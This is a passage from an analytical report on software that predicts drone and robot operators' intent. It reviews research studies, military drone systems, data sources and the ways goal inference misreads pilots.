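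Shared control can also work without estimating the pilot's goal. *From Novice to Skilled* describes an earlier search-and-rescue drone that turned the pilot's inputs into waypoints and planned a safe path between them. This design can still pick a route the pilot would not have chosen, but it has no learned expectations that would make it discount an unusual command.

### Training an assistant on simulated pilots

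The best evidence from drones comes from three studies by Kal Backman, Dana Kulić and Hoam Chung at Monash University in Australia. Their software uses a neural network that receives a compressed version of the view from the drone's downward-facing cameras, the drone's motion and the pilot's commands, and outputs its own command. The software has no list of goals and calculates no explicit probabilities. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many actions and learns from a score. In the landing studies, the score depended on reaching the pilot's chosen platform. The network never received that choice as an input, so to score well it had to infer the platform from how the pilot flew.

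This training takes far too many landings for human volunteers, so the researchers used simulated pilots. Those in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* vary in how readily they go along with the software, how well they judge distance, how sharply they move the stick and how fast they like to fly. Each one starts with an imperfect idea of where its platform is and corrects it as it flies:

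new estimate = old estimate + α × (software's command − pilot's command) / K₁ + β × (true position − old estimate) / K₂

Here α is the simulated pilot's willingness to follow the software, β is the pilot's skill at judging distance, and K₁ and K₂ are scaling constants. A pilot with a high α revises its estimate of the platform's position in response to the software's steering. The true position stays fixed during each landing, so these pilots can misjudge their goal but never abandon it. A network trained on them therefore has no examples of a pilot breaking off a landing.

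The training also used a second network, which evaluated the first one's commands and received the correct platform as an input. Without this information, the system landed safely on the correct platform only 55% of the time at the end of training. Versions with it reached that rate in the first 22% of training. The second network is not used when the drone flies with a real pilot.

In all three studies, the drone flies the average of the two commands, so a in the blending formula is fixed at 0.5. In the first study, however, the software stops contributing when its command is very small. The network can still vary its influence through the command it outputs. If it copies the pilot's command, it changes nothing, and if it sends the exact opposite, the two cancel out and the drone stays where it is. In the second study, the network made little difference when the drone was more than about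 1.5 metres from the platform, and its influence grew as the goal became clearer.

| Study | Participants | Task | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* | 33, simulated drone | Land on the instructed platform out of five | 26.44% | 74.85% |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* | 28, real drone | Land on the instructed platform out of nine | 51.4% | 98.2% |
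| *From Novice to Skilled* | 29, real drone | Land facing the right way | 16.67% | 95.59% |
| *From Novice to Skilled* | 29, real drone | Photograph a platform from above, correctly aligned | 54.29% | 96.22% |

In the last study, all 29 participants flew only with help, and the figures without help come from ten of them who returned the following week. Their extra practice should have favoured the flights without help, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the gap. Most participants in the three studies had little experience of flying drones. In the studies with a real drone, participants stood 11 metres from the centre of the arena, which makes distance hard to judge. A skilled pilot with a good video feed would gain less from the help.

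#### When the software chose the wrong platform

*Learning to Assist Drone Landings* gives the clearest evidence of software misreading a drone pilot's goal, though only in simulation. The software inferred the correct platform 79.34% of the time. With its help, participants landed safely on some platform in 93.76% of attempts, so nearly one attempt in five ended with a safe landing on the wrong platform. Many of the novices misjudged the distance and aimed for the gap between two platforms, so their commands fitted either one.

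With the software's help, the median distance between the landing point and the instructed platform fell from 1.06 to 0.29 metres, but the variance nearly doubled, from 1.24 to 2.33 square metres. Most landings were near the instructed platform, while a separate group was about four metres off, the average distance between platforms. In about two-thirds of the landings on a wrong platform, the pilot was trying to descend during the last three seconds. In another fifth, the pilot did little or nothing while the software guided the drone down. Both kinds of behaviour gave the software little evidence against its estimate of the pilot's goal.

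The researchers argue that a pilot would rather land safely in the wrong place than crash, and the crash rate fell from 70.5% to 6.24%. That argument depends on the wrong goal being harmless, as it is when a drone lands on a platform four metres from the intended one. It does not apply to an armed drone that selects the wrong vehicle at the same distance.

#### Light cues and what participants disliked

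In the second study, 21% of participants said they most disliked not knowing what the assistant was doing, and one called it "completely invisible". Another 18% disliked that it landed the drone automatically near a platform, because they wanted to readjust the drone's position first, and 18% thought the drone descended too fast.

*From Novice to Skilled* therefore added red and green lights to the drone and let the network learn when to use them. Some simulated pilots would not descend or take a picture until they saw green, so the network had to learn to signal that the drone was in position. Participants quickly worked out what the colours meant without being told. The lights cut the time for an inspection by about a fifth and the distance flown by 18%, with no significant effect on success. Participants also reported less mental effort and preferred the lights to the other two versions,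 an augmented-reality headset and the assistant alone. Several said the headset was heavy or made it harder to see. With the assistant alone, participants mostly complained that they were unsure about the drone's position, the quality of the picture or what the assistant needed them to do.

The lights caused a new problem in one mission. The drone started close to its goal and already faced the right way, so the pilot's commands revealed little and the green light came late. Some pilots hovered over the platform waiting for the light when they would otherwise have tried to land, but the software needed a clearer command from them to turn it on.

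Pilots in the second study also flew faster and descended more aggressively in later landings as they came to trust the assistant, and some described themselves as "reckless". The average landing error rose from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed assisted landings came in the last four of each participant's ten attempts.

#### Confused pilots and deliberate risks

The software could do little to help pilots whose commands were wrong from the start. In the last study, participants could also rotate the drone, and many lost track of which way it was facing. They flew in directions they did not intend before the software had useful evidence of their goal. The arena's separate safety system intervened 119 times during assisted flights, compared with once in the entire previous study.

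In an outdoor test, Backman deliberately tried to land on an obstacle. The network output an opposing command and stopped the descent. This is the right response to a pilot who has misjudged a landing, but the network had learned from pilots who always wanted a safe landing, so it could not recognise a pilot who accepted the risk on purpose. A military pilot trying to land a failing drone on rough ground, away from people, might meet the same resistance.

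### Inferring intent from images with vision-language models

All the methods so far depend on goals the designers listed or behaviour they simulated. Vision-language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of images and text, add more general knowledge of what people do with objects. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who moves a jar of pasta when a laptop and a cooking pot are on the table. The jar may be closer to the laptop, but the operator probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot.

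CASPER helps an operator control a wheeled robot with two arms. While the operator drives the robot by hand, one model lists the actions that make sense in the scene, such as picking up the jar or going to the door. A second model uses recent images and movements to choose the most likely action. The software runs this second model several times in parallel and suggests an action aloud only if enough of the answers agree. The robot acts by itself only after the operator presses a key to confirm.

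Thirteen people tried it on three household and office tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, compared with 76.4% under manual control and 45.0% with an assistant that used Bayesian inference on the operator's inputs. The tasks suited a system with common sense, since several required knowing what objects are for. Liu and colleagues found that removing the agreement check led to more false predictions. Answers that agree can still be wrong, because they all come from the same model and can share a mistake.

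An operator's current action may not reveal what comes next. Someone who picks up an apple may be about to put it on a plate or hand it to a person. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) used 6,600 recorded robot episodes to train a model to describe both the current action and the "mission" it serves. They scored each description by how closely its meaning matched the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored about 0.82 for both actions and missions, while the best untrained alternative scored below 0.6. It scored about 0.72 on actions and missions whose descriptions had not appeared in training.

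The group then used the model with a real robot arm. The operator starts a task by hand, reads the predicted mission and approves it if it is right. The robot then finishes the task. In five trials per task, the trained model reduced the time under manual control by 35% and 40% compared with two general-purpose models in the same role. Jia and colleagues say that the model still makes errors and has no reliable measure of its own confidence, so the operator's approval is the main check on a wrong prediction.

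Both systems ask for confirmation before the robot takes over, so a wrong guess can't move the robot without the operator's approval. But confirmation adds delay. Jia and colleagues' model needs about 0.7 seconds for each prediction, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 14 metres. The pilot then has to read the suggestion and answer it over the same delayed link. A drone could use this method to propose its next task, such as searching a building that the pilot has begun to circle, but the method would be too slow for an urgent turn because the pilot would have moved the stick long before the question arrived.

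## Do military drones already predict their operators?

No military drone that armed forces or suppliers have described publicly predicts its operator's next command. Armed forces already use drones that can finish an attack without their operators. The software follows a target, carries out an order or, in one reported Russian design, picks targets itself. Several US research programmes have aimed to sense what an operator intends, but they have published no test of this on a military drone.

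In the table, "fielded" means forces use the system in operations, and "demonstrated" means its developers have shown it outside combat. "Researched" covers studies and funded programmes, and "proposed" covers designs on paper.

| System | Status | What the software responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock on attack drones in Ukraine | Fielded | A target the operator chose |
| SkyFall's P1-SUN interceptor drone | Fielded | A target the software marked, once the pilot lets go of the controls |
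| Swarmer's software for groups of drones | Fielded | The operator's orders |
| Scout AI's Fury | Demonstrated | A goal stated in words |
| BAE Systems' AI Drone Controller | Demonstrated | Spoken or typed instructions |
| BAE Systems' Project Intuity helmet | Demonstrated | Head movements, which control the display |
| Belgium's HADRON project | Researched | Commands by voice, gesture or touch |
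| US Army study of brain networks | Researched | Nothing, since the study involved no robot |
| US brain-computer interface programmes N3 and Firefox | Researched | Brain signals |
| Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming | Proposed | The operator's workload, attention and fatigue |

### Following a target

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a target-lock module that adds roughly $70 to the cost of an FPV drone. The module doesn't need a model of the pilot to track a target. The company's founder, Azhnyuk, told The Kyiv Independent that the software follows a group of pixels, which he hopes will stay near the centre of the target vehicle as the drone closes in.

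When a drone's target lock fails, the drone can appear to have misread its operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The image tracking probably failed, so a better estimate of the operator's intent would not have helped.

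Accounts differ on how well this technology works and how many drones carry it. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years, called it "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the average recognition range in combat as one kilometre. The Kyiv Independent describes target lock as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. The accounts may cover different cameras and different stages of the war. They may also describe different functions, since following pixels that a pilot has selected is much easier than recognising a tank unaided.

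Jamming explains much of the demand for autonomous navigation. Where jamming is heaviest, about nine in ten manually flown FPV drones fail, according to Resilience Media. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, because the drone no longer needs constant manual control or a stable link. Both figures support taking the pilot out of the last part of the flight, but neither measures whether a drone would perform better if it predicted the pilot's intent.

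The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone, flown in groups of two to six, that reportedly finds and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. The operator of such a drone gives no stick commands during the attack, so the drone has none to predict.

SkyFall's P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, leaves more to the pilot. In a demonstration described by DroneXL (2026), the onboard software detected a decoy long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot let go of the controls, the drone flew itself towards the decoy. If letting go always starts the attack, the software is applying a fixed rule and does not have to estimate what the pilot wants. SkyFall reports thousands of interceptions overall, but only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November.

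Among public claims, Swarmer's comes closest to describing software that learns from pilots. Its software coordinates groups of drones and was first used in combat in Ukraine in April 2024. In a February 2026 press release, Swarmer said that data from more than 100,000 combat missions informs its models and lets it replicate the performance of advanced pilots. A model that copies skilled pilots can fly in a pilot's place, but prediction requires working out what a particular pilot is about to do. The two could use similar methods, and engineers could in principle run a model of a pilot slightly ahead of the real pilot. But Swarmer describes replication rather than prediction, and its operators still set the target zone and order the strikes.

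### Following an order

Scout AI, a Silicon Valley startup, has shown its Fury software directing a team of drones that destroyed a target after simple spoken orders. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of a commander who says "find the red vehicle". Much like a subordinate given a commander's intent, Fury works out how to find it and can send other drones to look if it is out of sight.

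Fury could still misunderstand an order. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out in TechSpot that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely.

BAE Systems, a British arms company, has run live trials of a similar product with several cheap commercial air and ground vehicles. According to the company's *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025), the operator speaks or types an instruction, such as to search an area, and a language model turns it into commands that the vehicle already supports. If the software detects a possible threat, it alerts the operator and suggests an action, anticipating what the operator might want. The operator can then confirm the action, ask for more detail or give the vehicle a different task.

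In July 2026 the company also showed Project Intuity, an experimental helmet for fighter pilots who will command drones from the cockpit. According to Spider's Web's *Pilot spojrzy na niebo i wyśle rój do ataku. Wszystko zrobi hełmem* (2026), the helmet mainly tracks the direction of the pilot's head to place information in the pilot's view. BAE Systems is also working on eye tracking, which could supply a predictor with gaze data. For now the helmet is meant to display information, and pilots would direct their drones with explicit orders, such as to watch an aircraft or jam a radar.

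HADRON, a project funded by Belgian Defence, aims to let soldiers with little training fly drones. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) sets out plans for control by voice commands, a tablet, augmented reality and gloves that sense hand movements. The gloves come closest to manual flying because their gestures would set the drone's rotation and thrust. The software would have to recognise each gesture but not predict the next one. The project's AI tools would mostly analyse the drone's images, for example to tell friendly forces from enemies. The paper contains no flight results.

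Systems that interpret language and scenes need more computing power than small drones can easily carry. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the research organisation GovAI, estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It also finds that the most capable models are too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks. Running them on a distant computer would make the drone depend on a link that an enemy can jam. GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

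Those limits would not prevent basic operator prediction, since FoReCo makes its forecasts on a robot arm's small onboard computer. Computing power matters more for a predictor that has to understand the scene, such as one that uses a vision-language model. A shortage of onboard computing alone therefore cannot explain why no publicly described military drone forecasts stick commands.

### Sensing the operator's intent

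In 2017 James Christensen of the US Air Force Research Laboratory argued that autonomous systems would make decisions so fast that they would have to respond to the operator's intent as much as to control inputs. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users' Mind* explains that the idea appeals because, if waiting for a person slows the machine down, the military can try to make the person's orders arrive faster. Christensen was describing an aim, and he warned that a system that adapts to its user becomes less predictable, so the user has to understand what its actions are meant to achieve.

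Two years later, the US Army Research Laboratory promoted a study by comparing it to the way phones and search engines complete what a user is typing. Space War's *Robots to autocomplete Soldier tasks, new study suggests* (2019) presents the study as a step towards AI that recognises what a soldier is doing and helps to finish it. The study, *Cognitive chimera states in human brain networks* (Bansal, Garcia and colleagues, 2018), later appeared in *Science Advances*. It did not measure soldiers' brain activity during tasks, and it involved no robot.

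Bansal and colleagues used brain scans of 30 healthy people to measure how strongly 76 regions of each brain were connected. They then built a computer model of each brain, in which every region's activity rises and falls under the influence of the regions connected to it. They stimulated each region of each model in turn, giving 2,280 combinations of person and region. For each combination, they scored how closely the rhythms of each pair of nine larger brain systems, such as vision and attention, matched. They counted a pair as synchronised if its score exceeded 0.8.

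Usually, only some of the systems synchronised. Stimulating a well-connected region was more likely to synchronise all nine, and the correlation between a region's connections and whole-network synchrony was 0.81. Stimulating the same region could also produce different patterns in different people. This suggests that software reading an operator's brain might have to be fitted to that person, although the study did not test this. Jean Vettel, an Army neuroscientist and co-author, described recognising a soldier's current task as a future capability, and predicting the soldier's next movement would be harder still.

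A brain-computer interface is designed to read a command directly from brain signals. In an earlier project by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, a person with quadriplegia used one to fly a simulated aircraft. Reading a command differs from predicting one because the person has already formed the intention. The interface could save the time it takes to move a hand, but the command would still have to cross the link to the drone.

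In 2019, DARPA funded six organisations to develop wearable brain interfaces that need no surgery, through its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme (DARPA, 2019). It named control of drone swarms as one possible use. According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, the target was a device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, in 50 ms. DARPA has since marked the programme complete, but its summary gives no results and does not mention any drone flown with the technology.

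Firefox is at an earlier stage. DARPA announced it in August 2026 and scheduled a meeting for potential contractors for 21 September. The programme would use light to detect the tiny movements of nerve-cell membranes when the cells fire. DARPA's *Proposer Day* (2026) reports that an optical system has already recorded neural signals in humans. According to DARPA, current experimental models have only one sensor channel and produce more data than conventional computers can easily handle. The programme would last a proposed 36 months, and The Sociable's *DARPA 'Firefox' to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) quotes its goal of 100 channels. DARPA's programme summary covers sensing and data processing, and does not list controlling drones or predicting commands as a goal.

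Software could also monitor the operator's condition without trying to infer a command. In *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Samso Pericon (2026) proposes using brain signals, gaze and behaviour to estimate workload, attention and fatigue. The software could then simplify the display or recommend giving a task to someone else. She argues that these estimates should never directly authorise lethal action, and she wants developers to show that brain sensing works better than simpler methods based on gaze or behaviour. A brain-based intent predictor would face a similar comparison with one based on the pilot's stick movements, which a drone's control system already receives without a headset.

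### The search for a drone that acts on forecasts

A news search turned up Fury and other systems, but no armed drone that carries out its operator's predicted manoeuvres before the operator commands them. Secrecy limits what the search can show, because a classified programme could have tested the function, or a supplier could have built it into a flight controller and called it delay compensation.

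The absence of public evidence of prediction is probably more informative for cheap FPV drones than for large armed drones such as the MQ-9. Opposing forces can recover and examine FPV drones, and companies that make AI for them have commercial reasons to advertise new functions. Outsiders have fewer chances to inspect the MQ-9's software, and its satellite link has the kind of delay that prediction is meant to hide. None of this shows that either type of drone uses prediction.

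### Combat recordings as training data

To forecast pilots' stick commands, a military would need recordings of them. If the predictor also used the scene, the military would have to match each command to the video the pilot was watching at that moment. Public descriptions of the large combat archives from Ukraine mention video but not pilots' control inputs.

OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews by late 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Enabled Intelligence, a US company, offers another collection of more than half a million hours. Its chief executive told DefenseScoop that the labels cover objects seen from the air, types of vehicle and activity on the ground (*Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026).

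In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that allied countries and companies could train AI on the military's own data. The data include strike footage, surveillance video and recordings of targets taking evasive action (DroneXL, 2026). Companies may train models on the videos but cannot take copies away. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) explains that developers want such data to teach models to recognise shapes, patterns and the behaviour of people and machines. One resulting system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of targets in real time, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported by Janes. SkyFall trained the interceptor software in the demonstration on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. All of this teaches software about targets. Recordings of evasive action can help predict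 where a vehicle will go, but they do not show the pilot's stick inputs.

Engineers could estimate some control inputs from video, because the picture tilts and shifts as the drone turns. But wind and the onboard stabiliser also move the picture, and the drone responds to commands with a delay. Recording the commands directly would be better. A flight controller can store the commands it receives, but an attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it hits the target. The pilot's control equipment could keep a copy on the ground, including commands that jamming blocked.

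Forces may already keep private records of control inputs, and Swarmer does not specify what its "terabytes of proprietary data" contain. In 2017 Christensen said that military aircraft gathered a lot of data about their surroundings but very little about their pilots. Even good records of control inputs would include few pilots who turned away if the records came mainly from successful strikes.

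## How does the software misread an operator?

A stick movement is weak evidence of what a pilot wants. Pilots steer the same way towards different goals, make slips, change their minds and adjust to the software assisting them. More recordings of pilots breaking off attacks would help a predictor, but these sources of error would remain. The drone evidence comes mainly from simulated and indoor landings, and the other evidence comes from robot arms, ground robots and a computer game. The examples of a pilot breaking off an attack are inferred from how the methods work.

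### Early inputs that fit several goals

Suppose our pilot flies towards a vehicle 200 metres away, and a house stands 100 metres behind it on the same line. Until the drone reaches the vehicle, a flight to either one looks the same. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, analysed a predictor that assumes operators take efficient routes. The more a path departs from the best route to a goal, the less likely that goal becomes:

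P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

Measured by distance, the detour is the length of the path so far, plus the shortest remaining route to the goal, minus the shortest route from the start to the goal. A drone flying straight at the vehicle has made no detour towards either goal, so its path favours neither. If wind has pushed it 10 metres off the line after 150 metres, continuing to the vehicle makes the trip 1.3 metres longer than the direct route. Continuing to the house adds only 0.7 metres, so the predictor now slightly favours the house.

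A similar problem occurs with real operators. Tsagkournis, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition*, tested two predictors on recordings of four experienced operators driving a simulated ground robot. When the goals lay in a straight line, both predictors were right only about 68% of the time. Both initially predicted the second goal while the operators were heading for the first.

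In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, a version of the assistant that received the pilot's chosen platform as an input finished training with an average landing error 57% lower than comparable versions that had to infer the platform.

Using more of the pilot's earlier movements usually improves prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a predictor that considered where a movement started identified the right object for significantly more of the movement than one that always chose the nearest object. But when the pilot changes goal, the old evidence delays the software in recognizing the new one. If ten inputs during an approach each double the odds of "continue", the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and ten equally clear inputs the other way only bring them back to even. Aronson and Short (2024) describe this runaway confidence mathematically in *Control-Theoretic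 Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, where the effort needed to change goal grows in proportion to the earlier input. A pilot who breaks off late in a long approach therefore has little time to overcome a large amount of earlier evidence.

### Slips and unintended inputs

A pilot can also move a control by accident. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the input a person intends from the input the controller measures. Their software works backwards from the measured input:

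P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action)

The sum covers every input the person might have intended. The last term accounts for someone misremembering which control does what, and the second-to-last term accounts for a slip or faulty equipment. For example, a drone pilot who wants to climb might push the correct stick up but also slightly sideways, which makes the drone rotate as well.

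Ten people tried the software with a sip-and-puff controller, a straw that some wheelchair users operate with their breath. They steered a simulated robot along a set path, with 120 attempts in each of three conditions. The software either gave no help, blocked apparent slips, or replaced them with the input it inferred the person had intended. It had first learned each person's typical mistakes, and it intervened only when its uncertainty was low. Replacing slips made participants faster and more successful. Blocking slips made them slower than no help did, possibly because they had to stop and work out the right input.

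The software used the set path to determine which inputs were useful at each point. A drone pilot in free flight has no such path, so software that replaces unlikely inputs could remove the ones the pilot uses to change plan. Repeating the command might not help, since a filter could block it each time.

### A goal missing from the list

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, used a real robot arm to test how people cope when their goal is missing from the software's list of possible goals. Thirty passers-by used a joystick to try to pick up one of two cups of sweets, while the software inferred which of three goals they had, none of which was a cup. With control split equally between person and software, participants succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts, or 35%.

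The 16 participants who did worst then tried a version that gave them 80% of the control and halved the robot's speed. They succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Both the share of control and the speed changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that people can learn to overcome assistance that steers the wrong way, at least when they have several attempts and only some sweets are at stake.

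Operators may be unable to overcome a misreading if the software has full control and uses their inputs only to update its estimate of what they want. Aronson and Short conclude from their mathematical analysis that a user of such a system cannot steer away from the goals on its list. If a drone's list contains two buildings and the pilot wants to hover between them, each correction could only change which building the drone flies towards.

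Software could instead look for signs of a goal that isn't on its list. In *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, Bowman and Zhang (2025) treated sudden jumps in an operator's hand movement as possible changes of intent. They analysed 600 recorded movements by 25 people controlling a robot. The software found about 17 jumps per movement in a task with two goals, but it still found about ten in a task with only one. A sudden jump alone is therefore poor evidence of a new intention. Bowman and Zhang call recognising a new goal an open problem, and Welser, Quere and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shared Control in Clutter*, similarly describe giving correct assistance in scenes with many possible tasks as unsolved.

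### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift can come from the place, the pilot or the equipment. Tsagkournis and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, in two simulated environments. In a new layout with five goals spread over a wide area, it was right 44.9% of the time. Their other predictor, which used Bayes' rule and needed no training, was right 65.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that the random forest may have done poorly because its training layouts varied too little.

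A new pilot can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* compared an assistant trained on simulated pilots who varied in speed and stick handling with one trained on simpler simulated pilots. Over 1,000 simulated landings with varied pilots, the first succeeded 96.4% of the time and the second 81.6%. Among human participants flying without help, the average command ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 metres a second, excluding moments when they gave none, so the same push may be decisive for one pilot and routine for another.

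Stress and fatigue could also change a single pilot's inputs. Gopinath and colleagues list stress and equipment faults among the reasons a measured input differs from the intended one, and mention fatigue as a particular problem with sip-and-puff controls. The drone landing studies did not compare rested pilots with exhausted ones, so they cannot show how much accuracy a predictor would lose in combat.

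A damaged control can mislead software that predicts the pilot's intent. If a worn stick reads slightly left when the pilot lets go, a manual drone drifts left and the pilot corrects it. A predictor may instead count every reading as new evidence that the pilot wants to turn left. In an invented example where each reading raises the odds of a left turn by 2% and the software takes 50 readings a second, the odds grow 2.7-fold every second and about 140-fold in five seconds. Any predictor that treats a constant fault as a series of independent choices would have this problem.

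### Errors that feed on themselves

Predictions of an operator's movement become less useful the further ahead they reach, as FoReCo's forecasts do over a long gap. For one 14-second hand movement, Bowman and Zhang judged it reasonable to predict less than two seconds ahead.

Goal inference can reinforce its own errors through the drone's movement. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a simple measure of confidence that rises as the predicted goal gets closer:

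confidence = 1 − (distance to the goal / D), with a minimum of zero

D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 100 metres and a drone is 60 metres from a vehicle, so confidence is 0.4. If the software flies the drone 20 metres closer, confidence rises to 0.6, though the pilot has done nothing new. The software then takes a larger share of control and moves the drone closer still.

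*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a method, designed for robot arms, that helps the operator towards several possible goals at once, weighted by their estimated probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* tested it on a simulated drone. The drone's momentum carried it past its target and closer to other platforms, which raised their estimated probabilities and drew the drone further towards them. The method's average landing error was 0.40 metres, compared with 0.08 metres for the paper's own assistant.

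### Pilots who adapt to the software

The same robot-arm method assumes that users do not change their goals or actions in response to its help. To test this assumption, Aronson and Short also had 24 people play a computer game in their study of user adaptation. The players moved a ball around a screen to pop bubbles. They controlled the ball directly, shared control equally with the software, or gave inputs that the software used only to infer which bubble they wanted.

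More help from the software led to higher scores but less informative inputs. When the player and software shared control equally, one player "stopped caring about accuracy" because the system took care of it. Ten players described pressing keys at random when the software had full control, compared with one under direct control. Players also changed direction less as help increased. A predictor designed for players steering alone could misread these inputs.

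Some users go along with the machine's choice of goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) proposes a robot that keeps moving towards the goal it rates best if the user seems willing to adapt. Once the user follows the robot, their inputs no longer show what they originally wanted. Other users test the machine. When they had assistance, participants in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) deliberately operated at the edge of safety and sometimes worked against the assistance to see whether it would cope. They were much more cautious without it. Similarly, a drone pilot who wiggles the stick to see how the software responds is not steering towards a goal.

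*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) proposes software that keeps learning from its users. Training on each pilot's flights in this way could reduce misreadings, but it can also introduce new ones, because recordings of assisted flights mix what the pilot wanted with what the software did. For example, if the software softens left turns, the pilot may learn to push the stick fully left for a moderate turn. The original model may mistake that for a break-off. A retrained model may learn that full left means a moderate turn, leaving the pilot no stronger input for a real break-off. The labels can also be wrong. If engineers record each flight's endpoint as the pilot's goal, then whenever a pilot gives in to a wrong prediction, the training data will label that prediction as correct.

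### How forcefully should software act on a guess?

Dragan and Srinivasa ran a user study on how the strength of the assistance affects the consequences of a misreading. Eight students controlled a robot arm with their arm movements, which a camera system tracked. Their task was always to grasp the further of two objects on a table.

The study varied three things:

- **The prediction.** In the "right" condition, the researchers gave the robot the correct object. In the "wrong" condition, it predicted whichever object was nearest, so it stayed wrong until the participant moved closer to the correct one.
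- **The difficulty.** The object was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the participant could reach through the interface.
- **The assistance.** In timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. In aggressive mode, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

Every participant did all eight combinations, after practising without help. The average time was about 28 seconds. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer overall than timid assistance. The overall figure hides a large difference between right and wrong predictions:

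| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | About the same time in both modes | Timid faster |
| Hard task | Aggressive faster for every participant | Timid faster |

The interaction between aggressiveness and correctness was statistically significant, but the three-way interaction with difficulty was not (p = 0.11), so the study gives weaker evidence that the best mode also depends on difficulty.

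Participants mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. On easy tasks, when the prediction was correct, opinions were split, and some participants chose timid assistance because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in aggressive mode without realising they were not controlling it. Participants also moved less precisely in aggressive mode, which made their goals harder to predict.

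The robot was wrong by design in half the tasks, which is probably more often than a useful product would be. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong prediction lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. The estimate is based on tests with eight students and considers only time. An armed drone's mistakes could do far more harm than lost time, which would make the acceptable error rate much lower.

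### Why average accuracy misleads

Accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, so it can hide failures in rare manoeuvres. Suppose pilots make 1,000 manoeuvres, 10 of which are break-offs. A model that detects nine of the ten and wrongly predicts a break-off in 2% of the other 990 is about 98% accurate, but about 20 of its 29 break-off predictions are false alarms.

| | Actual break-offs | Other manoeuvres |
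|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a break-off | 9 | 19.8 |
| Model predicts something else | 1 | 970.2 |

The model is right in 979.2 cases, an accuracy of 97.9%, but only 9 of its 28.8 break-off predictions are correct, or about 31%. A useless model that never predicts a break-off would have a higher accuracy of 99%.

The mix of training examples can make this worse. Tsagkournis and colleagues trained their random forest on equal numbers of examples of each goal, a common way to keep a model from over-predicting the most frequent one. If engineers tested our break-off detector on equal numbers of break-offs and other manoeuvres, break-offs would be 50 times as common as in flight, and the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would make 98% of its break-off predictions correct. A model that learned its probabilities from such data would greatly overestimate the chance that a break-off it predicted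 in flight was real.

Accuracy averaged over time can also hide errors that cluster around a change of goal. In Tsagkournis and colleagues' simplest scenario, operators drove towards one goal and switched to another midway, and the random forest was right 95.6% of the time. If a trial lasted 30 seconds and all the errors came just after the switch, the predictor would be wrong for 1.3 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres a second to cover 26 metres.

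Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is when it makes a mistake. Log-loss penalises confident errors heavily, and a lower score is better. In the scenario where operators had to drive around obstacles, the random forest was less accurate than the Bayesian predictor (88.9% against 94.0%) but had the better log-loss (0.10 against 0.13). A designer who cares whether the stated probabilities can be trusted could therefore choose the random forest despite its lower accuracy.

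### When acting early pays

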